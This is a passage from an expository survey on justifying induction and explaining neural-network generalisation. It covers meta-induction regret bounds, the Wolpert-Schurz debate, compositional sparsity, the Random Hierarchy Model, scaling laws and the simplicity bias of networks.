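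The best rule in the model may still predict poorly, as the best straight line can when the true relationship is cubic. Sterkenburg and Grünwald acknowledge that the choice of model still needs a justification, and that trying to justify its assumptions soon leads beyond machine learning to Hume's original problem. The bound also assumes, as statistical theory usually does, that future cases come from the same source as the training examples. So this defence shows that induction works if the model is good and the source is stable, but gives no independent reason to expect either.

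This defence applies less well to deep learning. A large neural network can represent almost any continuous function, so restricting the candidates to such networks rules out very little. Much of the bias comes instead from the training procedure, which tends to find particular networks among the many that fit the data.

### Doing as well as the best available method

Since 2008, the philosopher Gerhard Schurz has worked on a defence of induction that needs no stable source. He starts from Hans Reichenbach's argument that people should use induction because it is the best they can do, even if nobody can show that it will succeed. The usual objection is that a clairvoyant might do better, and nobody can rule that out in advance. Schurz responds with a policy he calls meta-induction, which applies induction to the methods themselves. If a clairvoyant builds up a better record than the scientists,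 one should follow the clairvoyant.

In each round of what Schurz calls a prediction game, several methods predict an event, and the meta-inductivist sees their predictions and past scores before she makes her own prediction. The simplest policy is to copy the method with the best record, but this can fail completely. Suppose there are two weather forecasters, and whichever one she copies is wrong that day while the other is right. The forecasters keep overtaking each other, so she is always wrong even though each of them is right half the time.

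A safer policy is to average the methods' predictions, weighting each method by exp(η × its total score so far). The number η controls how strongly the weights respond to success. In the example, the two weights stay close to equal, so she predicts about a 50% chance of rain every day and scores about half a point per round, as both forecasters do.

The guarantee for this policy comes from machine learning. It assumes that each round's score lies between 0 and 1, and that averaging two predictions never costs more than the average of their separate penalties. With *m* methods, a fixed η and *n* rounds, the weighted average's total score falls short of the best method's by at most

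(ln *m*)/η + η*n*/8,

*whatever* the sequence of events. The first term is large if η is small, because the weights are then slow to pick out the best method. The second is large if η is large, because the weights then overreact to single rounds. Setting η = √(8 ln *m* / *n*) makes the terms equal and their sum as small as possible. The average shortfall per round is then at most

√(ln *m* / (2*n*)).

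For 10 methods and 1,000 rounds, η is about 0.136 and each term is about 17. The total shortfall is at most 34 points, or 0.034 per round. If the best method scores 80%, the weighted average scores at least 76.6%. With a million rounds, the shortfall is at most about 0.001 per round. These figures require knowing the number of rounds in advance. Schurz's version adjusts η as the game goes on and has a looser bound of 1.77 × √(ln *m* / *n*), which is 0.085 per round for 10 methods and 1,000 rounds.

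Schurz then argues in two steps. The first is a mathematical justification of meta-induction that assumes nothing about the world. The second is that meta-induction favours the methods with the best record, and inductive methods have so far beaten rivals such as clairvoyance, so experience justifies ordinary induction. He maintains that this is not circular, since the first step does not rely on experience.

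The guarantee in the second step concerns total scores, so it gives no assurance that induction will work tomorrow. Suppose a method that predicts patterns will continue is right for 1,000 rounds, and its opposite is right for the next 1,000. The weighted average does well in nearly all of the first 1,000 rounds and badly in nearly all of the second 1,000. Both methods end with 1,000 points and the weighted average has about the same, so the guarantee holds. Schurz claims only that meta-induction is optimal, and he adds that it cannot succeed without competent methods to draw on.

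### The exchange between Wolpert and Schurz

Wolpert (2021), in *The Implications of the No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Meta-induction*, replies that the theorems cover meta-induction too. A rule for combining methods also turns past data into predictions, so averaged over all sequences of bits it does no better than guessing. The regret bounds are compatible with this because they compare methods "head-to-head", on the same sequence, and two methods can have equal averages even if one wins by a lot on a few sequences and loses by a little on many. Wolpert accepts that this is a free lunch but denies that it is a reason to prefer meta-induction, because only expected performance counts in conventional Bayesian decision theory. He also thinks the bounds give weak support to real science, where researchers compare only a few theories at a time and seldom switch between them.

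Schurz answers that for infinite sequences, the uniform prior behind Wolpert's average gives a total probability of zero to the worlds in which meta-induction beats the methods it dominates. There are uncountably many such worlds, and Schurz thinks they are the only ones where intelligent prediction has any chance, so he argues against excluding them from the start. He rejects Wolpert's average over all priors for the same reason.

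In part of the exchange, Wolpert misreads Schurz. He attributes to Schurz a prior like Laplace's, under which every proportion of 1s is equally likely, and objects that statistical physics successfully treats every *arrangement* as equally likely. Schurz says that he never adopted this prior. His guarantee doesn't need any prior, since it holds for each sequence separately.

Wolpert's other example concerns cross-validation. Suppose every kind of mango a shopper has tasted is good and every other kind is bad. She has two learners, one that always predicts the more common label in the training set and one that always predicts the less common. Cross-validation chooses the first and is wrong about every new kind, while anti-cross-validation chooses the second and is always right. So cross-validation can fail where another method succeeds. Schurz agrees, but points out that his theorem covers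 only accessible methods, and here cross-validation has no access to anti-cross-validation's predictions. With access, meta-induction would come to follow anti-cross-validation. But meta-induction needs feedback after each prediction, and a shopper who has to judge all the new kinds before tasting any of them gets none.

Wolpert and Schurz therefore disagree less about the mathematics than about what counts as a reason to choose a method. Someone who trusts a particular prior can choose the method with the best expected score under it. A guarantee of never falling far behind the best competing method matters more to someone who has no prior to trust, which is the situation Hume's problem describes.

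### Short programs given what one already has

Schurz's theorem compares meta-induction with a given list of methods. Ebtekar and colleagues extend the idea to every accessible method. They count a method as accessible if a short program can produce it from all the information a learner already has, which they call the learner's information vantage point. This restricts the competing methods without restricting what the world can be like. Nature may not be computable, as Sterkenburg notes in discussing a similar proposal, but the prediction methods people can develop plausibly are.

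The information needed to obtain the text of *Hamlet* depends on what is already available. A computer with no other information needs the whole text, one with an internet connection needs only a short download command, and a person who knows the play by heart needs only the title. Having more information available does not always help. Jorge Luis Borges imagined a library of all possible 410-page books, but directions to a particular book would be about as long as the book, so the library would be useless as a source.

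Ebtekar and colleagues then use Solomonoff's mixture of all programs, with the difference that every program can consult the stored information *q*. They call this mixture *M*^q. Their main theorem compares it with any rival program *p* on any data *x*:

*L*(*M*^q, *x*) − *L*(*p*, *x*) ≤ *I*^q(*p* : *x*) + *c*.

Here *L* is total log loss, and *c* is a constant that depends only on the reference computer. The term *I*^q(*p* : *x*) is the number of bits the mixture would save on *x* if it were given *p* as well as *q*. Ebtekar and colleagues define this as the information that *p* holds about the data. So a rival can do substantially better only to the extent that its code already contains information about the data that *q* lacks.

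The proof uses the fact that a mixture given *p* could run it, and so would lose at most a constant more than *p* does. Any large advantage *p* has over the original mixture is therefore one the mixture would also gain from being given *p*, and that gain is the information term.

Suppose the data are the results of 1,000 coin tosses that have not happened yet. The mixture will almost certainly lose about 1,000 bits. A rival whose code happens to contain the results loses none, and its code holds about 1,000 bits of information about them. A second rival's code contains 1,000 random bits unrelated to the tosses. The earlier bound, based on program length, allows both rivals an advantage of at least 1,000 bits, while the new bound allows it only for the first.

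A second theorem shows that computation alone cannot produce such a rival. On average, a program's output holds no more information about the data than the program itself does, apart from a constant. A program that guesses 20 future tosses at random will get all of them right only about once in a million tries.

This gives a reason to prefer *f*₁(*x*) = *x* to the cubic *f*₂ in the example with 19 numbers. A learner could pick out *f*₁ after seeing only that 4 goes to 4. The formula for *f*₂ contains the numbers 4, 8 and 11, so a learner with ordinary stored information could not have picked it out before seeing all three observations. But the reason depends on what the learner has stored, since one whose stored information already featured *f*₂ would find it just as accessible as *f*₁.

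Like Schurz's theorem, this one concerns optimality, not reliability. It also limits only the total loss, so it does not settle what to predict in any single case. Leike and Hutter's mixture with a built-in prejudice about emeralds satisfies the same inequality with a slightly larger constant. Ebtekar and colleagues note that a suitable reference computer makes the constants small, but choosing a suitable computer again requires a preference among languages.

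The theorem also does not account for computing time. Ebtekar and colleagues remark that with unlimited computation, perhaps even Plato could have discovered the transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. Since no computer can run the full mixture, the guarantee does not apply to any learner people can build.

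## Locality, symmetry and composition in the functions the world presents

Any learner people can build has limited computing time, so it may fail to find a target function even if that function has a short description. Neural networks often succeed, and one explanation is that the functions people want them to learn have a structure that suits them.

A neural network consists of layers of units. Each unit takes a weighted sum of its inputs, with adjustable weights, and applies a fixed nonlinear function to the total. A shallow network has one layer of units between input and output, and a deep network has several. A shallow network can approximate any continuous function as closely as one likes, but may need an impractically large number of units.

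### The argument from physics

*Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?* (Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick, 2016) considers photographs with a million grey pixels, each with 256 possible values. There are 256^1,000,000 such photographs, so an arbitrary rule for the probability that each one shows a cat would take that many numbers to write down. Yet networks with thousands or millions of weights can estimate this probability quite well. The paper attributes their success to physics.

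They work with the quantity −ln *p*(*x*|*y*), where *p*(*x*|*y*) is the probability of the data *x* given their cause *y*. For example, *y* might be "cat" and *x* the pixels of an image. Physicists call this quantity the Hamiltonian and treat it as an energy. In general, it can have terms for every combination of variables, but in physics it is usually a polynomial of degree two to four.

Suppose a microphone records the air pressure at *n* moments. The table shows how each further assumption reduces Lin and colleagues' count of the parameters in the Hamiltonian.

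| Assumptions | Parameters | With 1,000 readings |
|---|---|---|
| None | No limit | No limit |
| Degree of at most two | (*n* + 1)(*n* + 2)/2 | 501,501 |
| Also locality: only neighbouring readings interact | 2*n* | 2,000 |
| Also symmetry: the same rule holds at every moment | 3 | 3 |

(Counting all the constant, linear, squared and neighbouring terms gives 3*n* in the third row, but the growth is still linear.) Networks can compute such polynomials with few units, because four units are enough to multiply two numbers to any desired accuracy.

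Lin and colleagues add that nature generates data in fairly simple steps. For example, about ten cosmological parameters determine the pattern of density in the early universe, which determines the radiation that reaches a telescope, which records about 10¹² numbers. They prove that working backwards one step at a time can preserve all the information the data contain about the cause. The ideal classifier is therefore also a chain of functions, which a deep network can copy. Flattening the chain can require many more units. They show that a network with one hidden layer needs at least 2ⁿ units to multiply *n* numbers to arbitrary accuracy. For eight numbers that is 256 units, while a deep network that multiplies them in pairs needs about 28.

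They acknowledge that a simple Hamiltonian generally becomes complicated if researchers record only some of the variables, or mixtures of them. Their results also concern how compactly a network can express a function, not how it learns one. Batterman and Woodward object that the functions of interest link pixels to everyday objects such as dogs, and that the low polynomial degree of physical laws does not explain how networks find those functions.

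A local, symmetric rule can also produce data that are very hard to predict. Rule 30, the cellular automaton that networks could not learn to predict, is one example. Poggio, Mhaskar and colleagues (2016) make a related point in *Why and When Can Deep* about the Game of Life, another local automaton, which can carry out any computation given enough space and time.

Poggio and colleagues conjecture that the explanation may lie in the brain. A neuron can connect to only a small fraction of the others, so brains have to use local methods, and people may mostly ask questions that such methods can answer. This idea fits language and object naming better than it fits the weather, which networks also predict well even though brains don't produce it.

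### How composition avoids the curse of dimensionality

Suppose a shopper rates mangoes from eight measurements, each on a scale from 0 to 1. If she divides each scale into ten intervals, a table of ratings needs 10⁸ entries, one for each combination. The number of entries grows exponentially with the number of measurements, a problem known as the curse of dimensionality.

Now suppose the rating has the form

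*h*₇(*h*₅(*h*₁(*x*₁, *x*₂), *h*₂(*x*₃, *x*₄)), *h*₆(*h*₃(*x*₅, *x*₆), *h*₄(*x*₇, *x*₈))).

For instance, *h*₁ might combine colour and softness into ripeness. Each of the seven functions has only two inputs, so it fits in a 10 × 10 table, and the whole rating takes 700 entries.

Poggio and colleagues turn this idea into bounds for neural networks. Let *d* be the number of variables, ε the largest error allowed, and *m* the smoothness of the function, meaning the number of times one can differentiate it and still get continuous, bounded results. Apart from constants, the number of units needed is

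ε^(−*d*/*m*) for a general function, and (*d* − 1) · ε^(−2/*m*) for one composed in pairs.

With *d* = 8, *m* = 1 and ε = 0.1, the comparison is 100 million units against 700. With sixteen variables, it is 10¹⁶ against 1,500. The proof for composed functions approximates each part separately. The errors stay small because slight errors in a smooth part's inputs cannot change its output much.

The larger bound applies to the worst function of a given smoothness, so it does not prove that a shallow network needs 100 million units for every function composed in pairs. Other mathematicians have proved exponential gaps between shallow and deep networks for particular functions. For some composed functions, such as a simple sum, depth gives no advantage.

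Smoothness alone could also overcome the curse of dimensionality, but only if *m* grows with the number of variables. With *m* = 8, the bound for a general function of eight variables falls to ten units. In *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data*, Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues (2023) cite an estimate that the photographs in ImageNet vary in about 50 independent ways. *m* would have to be about that large, which they consider unrealistic.

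Symmetry helps less than locality does. If the functions within each level of the mango rating were the same, three tables would replace seven, a substantial reduction but not an exponential one. Poggio and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They used convolutional networks, in which each unit takes input from a small patch of the picture and units at different positions normally share weights. Even without shared weights, these networks did much better than networks whose units took input from the whole picture.

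### Does every computable function qualify?

*Efficient Turing Computability, Compositionally Sparse DAGs, and Neural Approximation* (Poggio, 2025) argues that every efficiently computable function is composed of small parts. A function is efficiently computable if the number of steps needed to compute it grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. Each step changes the computer's memory by a rule that looks at only a few symbols, so one can draw the whole computation as a circuit of logic gates with at most three inputs each, and replace each gate with a few neural units. The circuit's size also grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length.

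*A Theory of Deep Learning Must Include Compositional Sparsity* (2025) proves the same theorem and acknowledges that the property is "not very restrictive". The property still excludes nearly all functions. With 30 yes-or-no inputs, a circuit of 1,000 two-input gates takes about 24,000 bits to describe, while an arbitrary function takes about a billion (2³⁰). By the bound given earlier for a finite set of rules, ten million examples would be enough for the circuit with the fewest training errors to have an error rate within three percentage points of the best circuit's. But the learner would have to find the circuit with the fewest training errors among about 2^24,000 candidates, and the theorem gives no practical way to do that.

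The theorem is therefore too general to explain why networks learn so well, since it applies equally to a program that recognises cats and to a cipher designed to produce patterns nobody can learn. Poggio and colleagues had warned in 2016 that composition in this general sense does not guarantee that deep networks approximate a function well.

*Comprehensive OOS Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms with Statistical Decision Theory* (2024) raises the opposite worry, that some physical functions lack the property. Its example is the path of a body under the gravity of many others, which depends on all of them at once. However, a program can calculate the pull between each pair of bodies, add up the results, move everything a short distance and repeat, using only a few inputs for each operation. Long forecasts are difficult because they need a great many operations, and small errors can grow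 at every step.

### The Random Hierarchy Model

Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues invented the Random Hierarchy Model to measure how many examples a network needs, which bounds on units do not show. The model is an artificial classification task that works like a grammar. Each class label can turn into any of *m* strings of *s* symbols, where *m* now stands for the number of alternatives. Each of those symbols can turn into any of *m* strings of lower-level symbols, and so on for *L* levels. The rules are random, except that two different symbols never produce the same string. Strings that come from the same symbol are synonyms. The learner sees only the bottom row of symbols and the label.

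Deep networks learned the task from about

*n*_c · *m*^*L*

examples, where *n*_c is the number of classes. With eight classes, eight alternatives, eight symbols on each level, strings of two and three levels, each input has eight symbols. There are 8⁸, or about 17 million, possible inputs, but 8 × 8³ = 4,096 examples are enough. Doubling the length of the input adds a level, which multiplies the number of examples by eight but squares the number of possible inputs. In tests with two levels, shallow networks needed a fixed share of all possible inputs.

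The deep networks succeed because a learner can group synonyms by counting how often each string occurs with each class. Two synonyms occur equally often with each class, while two unrelated strings usually do not. Let *v* be the number of symbols on each level and *P* the number of examples. The relative size of the differences between unrelated strings is about √(*mv*/*m*^*L*), and that of the random errors in the counts is about √(*n*_c*mv*/*P*). The two are equal when *P* = *n*_c*m*^*L*, which matches the experiments. At about the same number of examples, the networks' inner layers stopped reacting when the researchers swapped one synonym for another. Depth alone was not enough, because deep networks failed when their training left their inner features almost unchanged.

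For CIFAR-10, Cagnetta and colleagues assumed three levels and 5 to 15 synonyms, which implies that a network needs between about 1,000 and 30,000 examples, similar to what modern networks need. This comparison is a weak test, because nobody has measured the number of levels or synonyms in photographs.

### Extensions to language

Predicting the next symbol of a sentence generated by such a grammar is a similar task. According to *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (2025), networks learn it in steps, each adding the rules for one more level of the tree. Even when some strings are more common than others, as in Zipf's law, the long-run rate of improvement still depends only on the hierarchy. *Grammar Sparsity Sets How Transformers Learn Random Languages* (2026) reports that transformers learn the levels one by one when each symbol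 has many possible expansions.

Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, extended the approach to real text. The correlation between two tokens (words or pieces of words) *n* places apart falls roughly as *n*^−β. In a text of *P* tokens, random errors in measuring it are about 1/√*P*, so a network can make use of tokens up to about *P*^(1/(2β)) places back. The avoidable uncertainty about the next token falls as *n*^−γ when the network can use *n* earlier ones. Putting these together gives

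avoidable error ∝ *P*^(−γ/(2β)).

For a collection of simple stories, the measured values γ = 0.325 and β = 0.88 give a predicted exponent of 0.185. For Wikipedia articles, the predicted exponent is 0.141. The learning curves of transformers agreed with both predictions. With an exponent of 0.185, training on ten times as much text removes about a third of the avoidable error.

Earlier explanations of scaling laws lacked a test like this, in which the exponent is calculated from statistics of the text and not from the learning curve. Estimating γ did require trained networks, but different kinds of network gave similar values. The experiments covered contexts of a few tens of tokens, far shorter than those of current language models. They are only indirect evidence of hierarchy, since the formula uses the two rates of decline and would hold whatever caused them.

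Real sentences can also have two meanings, as "I saw her duck" does, whereas the original model allows no ambiguity. The model's tree has a fixed shape, unlike the trees of real sentences, though *A theory of platonic representations in language models* (2026) notes a recent extension to trees of varying shape.

### Representing a function and finding it

Sterkenburg and colleagues separate representation, or which functions a network can express, from optimisation, or how training picks one of them. The bounds for functions composed in pairs and Poggio's theorem are both about representation. *An expressivity analysis of hierarchical modelling in deep transformers via bounded-depth grammars* (2026) is too, and proves that some setting of a deep transformer's weights predicts the next word for any grammar of fixed depth. *Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality in Deep Neural Networks* (2023)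 adds that a moderate number of examples can contain enough information to reconstruct such a function, although standard training cannot in practice extract it.

*Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining* (Ren, Dandi and colleagues, 2026) proves that a deep convolutional network can be trained to learn the Random Hierarchy Model from roughly *m*^*L* examples, ignoring smaller factors. The method trains one layer at a time, from the bottom up, and each layer learns to predict the label from a single short string. Synonyms then get nearly the same output, so the next layer can treat them as one symbol.

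The proof needs favourable conditions. The designers must know the length of the strings and build the network to match the tree. No string may be too rare, and strings that are not synonyms must differ measurably in how they relate to the label. Ren and colleagues did not prove that shallow networks fail, which remains a conjecture supported by experiments. Ordinary training also adjusts all the layers together. (The section on learning a bias from many tasks covers networks that acquire compositional skills through training.)

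Parity violates the condition about the label. Suppose each input has 100 bits, and the label says whether the number of 1s in some unknown subset of them is odd. A chain of two-input gates can easily compute the label. But knowing only some of the relevant bits doesn't help predict it, as with the three-pixel patterns described earlier, so a network can't build on partial success. Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues removed all such partial clues from their model, which makes it a generalisation of parity. Deep networks then did little better than guessing, even after training on more than 90% of the possible inputs, particularly when there were more than two symbols.

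Parity is hard for this kind of training but not for every learner. Each example gives one equation about which bits belong to the subset, and a learner can almost always find the subset from about 110 examples using simple algebra. A secure cipher, like the pseudorandom generators discussed earlier, is hard for every learner with realistic computing time, even though about 150 yes-or-no examples are enough in principle to identify a 128-bit key.

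Such functions can be easy to learn when the examples show the intermediate steps. Poggio argues that for every efficiently computable function, there is a set of worked examples from which even a simple next-symbol predictor can learn it efficiently. For parity, the examples could show the running result after each bit of the subset, so the learner would only have to learn a four-row table. For a cipher, the intermediate steps would reveal the key.

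## The simplicity bias of neural networks

A network that can express the right function can usually also express many wrong ones that fit the same examples. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) showed how wide a range of functions networks can fit. They trained the same standard networks on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training photographs in ten classes, once with the original labels and once with every training label replaced by a random one. The networks learned at least 99.8% of the training labels in both cases.

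| Network | Weights | New photographs correct, real labels | New photographs correct, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception (convolutional) | 1.6 million | 86% | 10% |
| AlexNet (convolutional) | 1.4 million | 76% | 10% |
| Fully connected, three hidden layers | 1.7 million | 52% | 10% |

Guessing would also give 10% accuracy. The networks had the same size, design and training method for both sets of labels, so none of these can explain the difference on its own. A larger network even learned 95% of more than a million random labels from a thousand classes.

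Statistical theory explains success on new data by the small size of the family of functions a learner chooses from. But training doesn't confine networks to a small part of what they can express, because a learner confined in this way would have failed to fit the random labels, as Sterkenburg and colleagues point out. Standard techniques for restraining networks, such as penalising large weights, don't explain the success either. When Zhang and colleagues switched two of these off, Inception's accuracy on new photographs fell only from 89% to 86%. So the networks' bias must be mainly a preference for some of the functions that fit the data, without excluding the rest.

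### Random weights and simple functions

Many settings of a network's weights compute the same function, and some functions have far more settings than others. Randomly chosen weights are more likely to produce those functions, and a general result suggests that they are the simple ones. Dingle, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Input–output maps are strongly biased towards simple outputs*, consider any rule that turns inputs into outputs, as a network's design turns weights into functions. Let P(*x*) be the probability that a random input gives the output *x*.

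A program can run through all the inputs, count how often each output occurs, and assign shorter code words to the more common outputs. The code word for *x* then needs about log₂(1/P(*x*)) bits. Anyone who has the rule, the number of inputs and the code word can recover *x*. If the rule itself has a short description, it follows that

*K*(*x*) ≤ log₂(1/P(*x*)) + constant, or P(*x*) ≤ 2^(−*K*(*x*) + constant).

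An output that occurs one time in a thousand can be described in about ten bits plus a fixed overhead. No algorithm can compute *K*(*x*) for every *x*, so Dingle and colleagues estimate it with file-compression methods. Using this estimate gives the bound that Johnston and colleagues applied to evolving shapes.

The bound is only an upper limit, so it makes complex outputs rare but allows simple ones to be rare too. Even a rule that makes all outputs equally common satisfies it. The bound also applies only to simple rules. When Dingle and colleagues used a random table of 32 × 32 numbers as the rule, some outputs were much more common than others, but the common outputs were not the simple ones. *Exploring Simplicity Bias in 1D Dynamical Systems* notes that it is still unclear which systems will show the bias, so researchers have to test for it.

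Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, tested a network with seven yes-or-no inputs and two layers of 40 units. Seven such inputs have 128 combinations, so there are 2¹²⁸, or about 3 × 10³⁸, possible functions, and the network can express almost all of them. They chose its weights at random up to ten billion times and recorded which function it computed. If all functions had been equally likely, almost certainly none would have come up twice. Instead, the frequencies closely followed Zipf's law, with the function at rank *r* having a probability of

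1/(128 ln 2 · *r*) ≈ 1/(89*r*).

By this formula, the most common function comes up about 1% of the time. All the common functions had low complexity, and changing the distribution of the random weights made little difference. After training, the network made more errors on new inputs when the target function was more complex, and it did badly on random targets.

### Why spare units favour small networks

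Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues (2024), in *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias*, prove one reason for this pattern. Suppose a network has 100 inputs, one hidden layer of 1,000 units and one output, and each weight is drawn uniformly at random from 16 values, including zero. The network has 101,000 weights, so the probability of drawing any exact setting of them is 16^−101,000, or 2^−404,000.

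Some functions need only ten units. The large network computes such a function if ten of its units copy a ten-unit network that computes it and the other 990 have outgoing weights of zero. This fixes 1,000 incoming weights and 1,000 outgoing ones. The other 99,000 weights can have any values, because they feed only into units that have no effect. The function's probability is therefore at least 16^−2,000, or 2^−8,000, which is far larger.

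Buzaglo and colleagues then consider a learner that draws random networks until one fits all the training examples. If a random network computes the target function with probability *p*, the learner's error is below ε with probability at least 1 − δ once the number of examples exceeds

[ln(1/*p*) + 3 ln(2/δ)] / ε.

The learner needs at most about 1/*p* draws, so in effect it chooses from a family of about 1/*p* functions drawn before it saw the data. The usual guarantee for small families therefore applies. In the example, about 56,000 training examples are enough for an error below 10% with 95% confidence. Doubling the number of units doubles the number of weights but raises the number of training examples needed by only half.

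This guarantee requires a small network that labels every example correctly, and for random labels there almost certainly isn't one. No one could run the learner either, since it might need 2^8,000 draws. Real training adjusts the weights step by step, so it could favour quite different functions, though there is some evidence that it doesn't. Buzaglo and colleagues cite small experiments from 2023 by Ping-yeh Chiang and others, in which random networks that fitted the data did as well on new data as trained ones.

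Small networks are also not quite the same as short programs. Ebtekar and colleagues note that a small network can encode a small logic circuit, but that it is not yet clear whether the bias extends to all short programs.

### Weakening the bias

To show that the bias causes networks' success, researchers need to change it and see how well the networks then perform. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, changed the bias through their choice of activation function, the fixed nonlinear function that each unit applies to its total input. Increasing the typical size of the random weights weakens the bias in networks that use tanh, an S-shaped function, but hardly changes it in networks that use the common ReLU function, which returns positive inputs unchanged and zero otherwise.

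Mingard and colleagues trained tanh networks on 64 of the 128 combinations of seven binary inputs until they fitted perfectly, then tested them on the other 64. Networks with a weaker bias towards simple functions made significantly more errors on simple targets than those with a stronger bias, but both did badly on very complex targets. A learner that picked at random from the 2⁶⁴ functions that fit the training data did no better than chance on any target. The no-free-lunch theorem implies that all three learners do equally badly when averaged over all targets.

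Even the weaker bias made the simplest functions about 10²⁵ times as probable as the average function. This was not enough, because the number of functions with complexity *K* grows as 2^*K*. If the probability of each one falls as 2^−*K*, the two effects cancel, and a random network is about as likely to have high complexity as low. If it falls only as 2^−α*K*, with α below one, the functions of complexity *K* have a total probability proportional to

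2^*K* · 2^(−α*K*) = 2^((1−α)*K*).

A random network is 256 times as likely to have a complexity of 100 as of 20 when α = 0.9, and about a trillion times as likely when α = 0.5. In the experiments, networks with the weaker bias typically ended up with functions more complex than the target.

Networks trained on handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10 also did worse when they started with larger weights. This is weaker evidence, because these networks have too many possible functions to measure the bias as fully, and larger starting weights may affect training in other ways. Mingard and colleagues could not make the bias much stronger than usual, so they could not test whether the usual strength is best. They claim to explain only why large networks generalise at all. Differences between good networks probably have other causes, including biases from training itself.

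According to Sterkenburg and colleagues, *Neural Redshift* (Teney et al., 2024) traces the simplicity bias to the ReLU activation function and argues that the bias suits image classification but not every task. Together with the tanh results, this suggests that the bias comes from particular design choices and is not common to all neural networks. Engineers kept the designs that worked on their problems, so the bias may partly reflect those problems.

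### Short descriptions of real data

A preference for simple functions helps only if the target functions are simple. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2024) argue in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* that real data sets from very different fields have short descriptions, and that this is why one kind of network can learn so many of them.

They begin with a no-free-lunch theorem of their own. A classifier that gives each possible label a probability can also compress the labels, because a label with probability *q* takes about log₂(1/*q*) bits to record. Adding the length of the classifier gives a complete description of the labels. But if someone chose *n* labels at random from *C* classes, there is almost certainly no description much shorter than *n* log₂ *C* bits. With probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier *p* therefore satisfies

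CE(*p*) ≥ ln *C* − (ln 2 / *n*) · [*K*(*p*) + 2 log₂ *K*(*p*) + log₂(1/δ) + *c*].

Here CE(*p*) is the average of ln(1/*q*) over the correct labels, *K*(*p*) is the length of the classifier's shortest description, and *c* is a constant. A classifier that guesses has a CE of ln *C*. For a million random labels from ten classes, a classifier with a 100,000-bit description can give the correct labels a typical probability of at most about 10.7%, compared with 10% for guessing.

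A classifier can thus fit random labels only by storing them. This is consistent with Zhang's results, because 50,000 random labels from ten classes contain about 166,000 bits, and the networks had over a million weights to store them in.

Real labels, by contrast, can often be compressed. Goldblum and colleagues trained networks on two collections of photographs and on a range of tables, but allowed training to adjust only 250 to 5,000 numbers, which they then rounded. They described each data set's labels using these numbers, a program of about 2.5 kilobytes, and the bits needed to record the labels given the network's predictions. For most of the data sets, the total was well below *n* log₂ *C*. They had made all classes in the tables equally common, so the savings there did not come from one label being more frequent than the others.

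They also gave tables to convolutional networks designed for photographs. The tables covered subjects such as airline delays and clicks on web pages, and each column became one pixel of an image. Neighbouring pixels in these images had no special relation, yet the networks still predicted well. To explain this, Goldblum and colleagues used a guarantee that holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

error on new data ≤ training error + √([*K* ln 2 + ln(1/δ)] / (2*n*)),

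where *K* is the length in bits of the compressed network. With 5,000 bits, a million examples and 99% confidence, the last term is about four percentage points. For the tables, the guarantee accounted for most of the networks' accuracy. This does not make vision networks the best choice for tables, where decision trees tend to do better. It does suggest that a network can succeed on data that lack the structure it was designed for.

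### Language models and simple sequences

Goldblum and colleagues found a similar preference in GPT-3, a language model OpenAI introduced in 2020. They generated number sequences from short formulas that used addition, multiplication, integer division, the number 2 and the position *i*. For example, (2 + *i*) × *i* gives 0, 3, 8, 15 and so on. The probability GPT-3 assigned to a sequence fell exponentially with the length of its shortest formula. The largest version, with 175 billion parameters, assigned simple sequences higher probabilities than much smaller versions did.

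GPT-3 could have learned this preference from its training text. Goldblum and colleagues therefore also tested GPT-2, an earlier model, with random weights instead of trained ones. They had it produce sequences of two symbols, and measured each sequence's complexity as the length of the shortest block that produces it when repeated. A constant sequence has a complexity of 1, and an alternating one 2. Among sequences of ten symbols, untrained GPT-2 produced the simple ones far more often than a fair coin would. The table gives the averages for sequences of 100 symbols.

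| Source | Average complexity |
|---|---|
| Uniformly random sequences | 98.36 |
| GPT-2 Base, untrained | 98.00 |
| GPT-2 Base, trained | 60.81 |
| GPT-2 Large, trained | 46.34 |

With 100,000 sequences from each source, the difference between the first two rows is too large to be chance, but it is tiny compared with the effect of training. It would be fully explained if about one in 270 of the untrained model's sequences were constant. That would still be a strong bias towards the simplest sequences, because a fair coin almost never gives a constant sequence of that length. But most of a trained language model's preference for simplicity evidently comes from its data.

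### A missing theorem

In August 2026, Sterkenburg and colleagues argued that the simplicity bias does not yet explain why networks generalise. A classical theorem connects the capacity of a family of functions to fit arbitrary labels with the gap between training error and error on new data. Newer explanations rely on the simplicity of the one function that training selects from an enormous family, but Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no comparable theorem about the simplicity of individual functions.

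These two kinds of simplicity do not always coincide. In the 19-number example, the 361 cubics get the same guarantee as the 361 straight lines. Conversely, the curves sin(α*x*) have only one adjustable number, α, but any number of points can be placed so that each possible labelling of them is fitted by some curve in the family. The simplicity of a single function also depends on the language used to describe it. Sterkenburg and colleagues therefore think that calling the networks' bias "Occam's razor" makes a substantial assumption look like a familiar rule of method.

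No theorem can guarantee, for every problem, that a network that fits its training data perfectly will have a small gap between its training error and its error on new data. Such a network has zero training error, so the gap equals its error on new data. A guarantee that the gap is always small would therefore mean low error on every problem, which the worst-case no-free-lunch theorem rules out. A theorem about such networks has to assume something about the problem. Buzaglo and colleagues, for example, assume that a small network gives the correct labels.

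Sterkenburg and colleagues consider three ways to justify such an assumption and endorse none. One is to hold that the world is simple. The philosopher Eddy Keming Chen proposed in 2025 that simpler propositions are more likely to be laws of nature. He accepts that this principle has no ultimate justification, but argues that people need one like it to explain how induction works. Sterkenburg and colleagues find it hard to believe such a strong claim about the world in general. The success of machine learning might be evidence for the claim, but then using the claim to explain that success would be circular.

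Alternatively, people may be partly responsible for the simplicity of the data. When they decide what to measure, sort things into classes and put the results in a standard form, they could create simple patterns without intending to. This seems plausible for a curated collection of photographs with ten labels, but less so for text from the internet, which developers mostly take as they find it.

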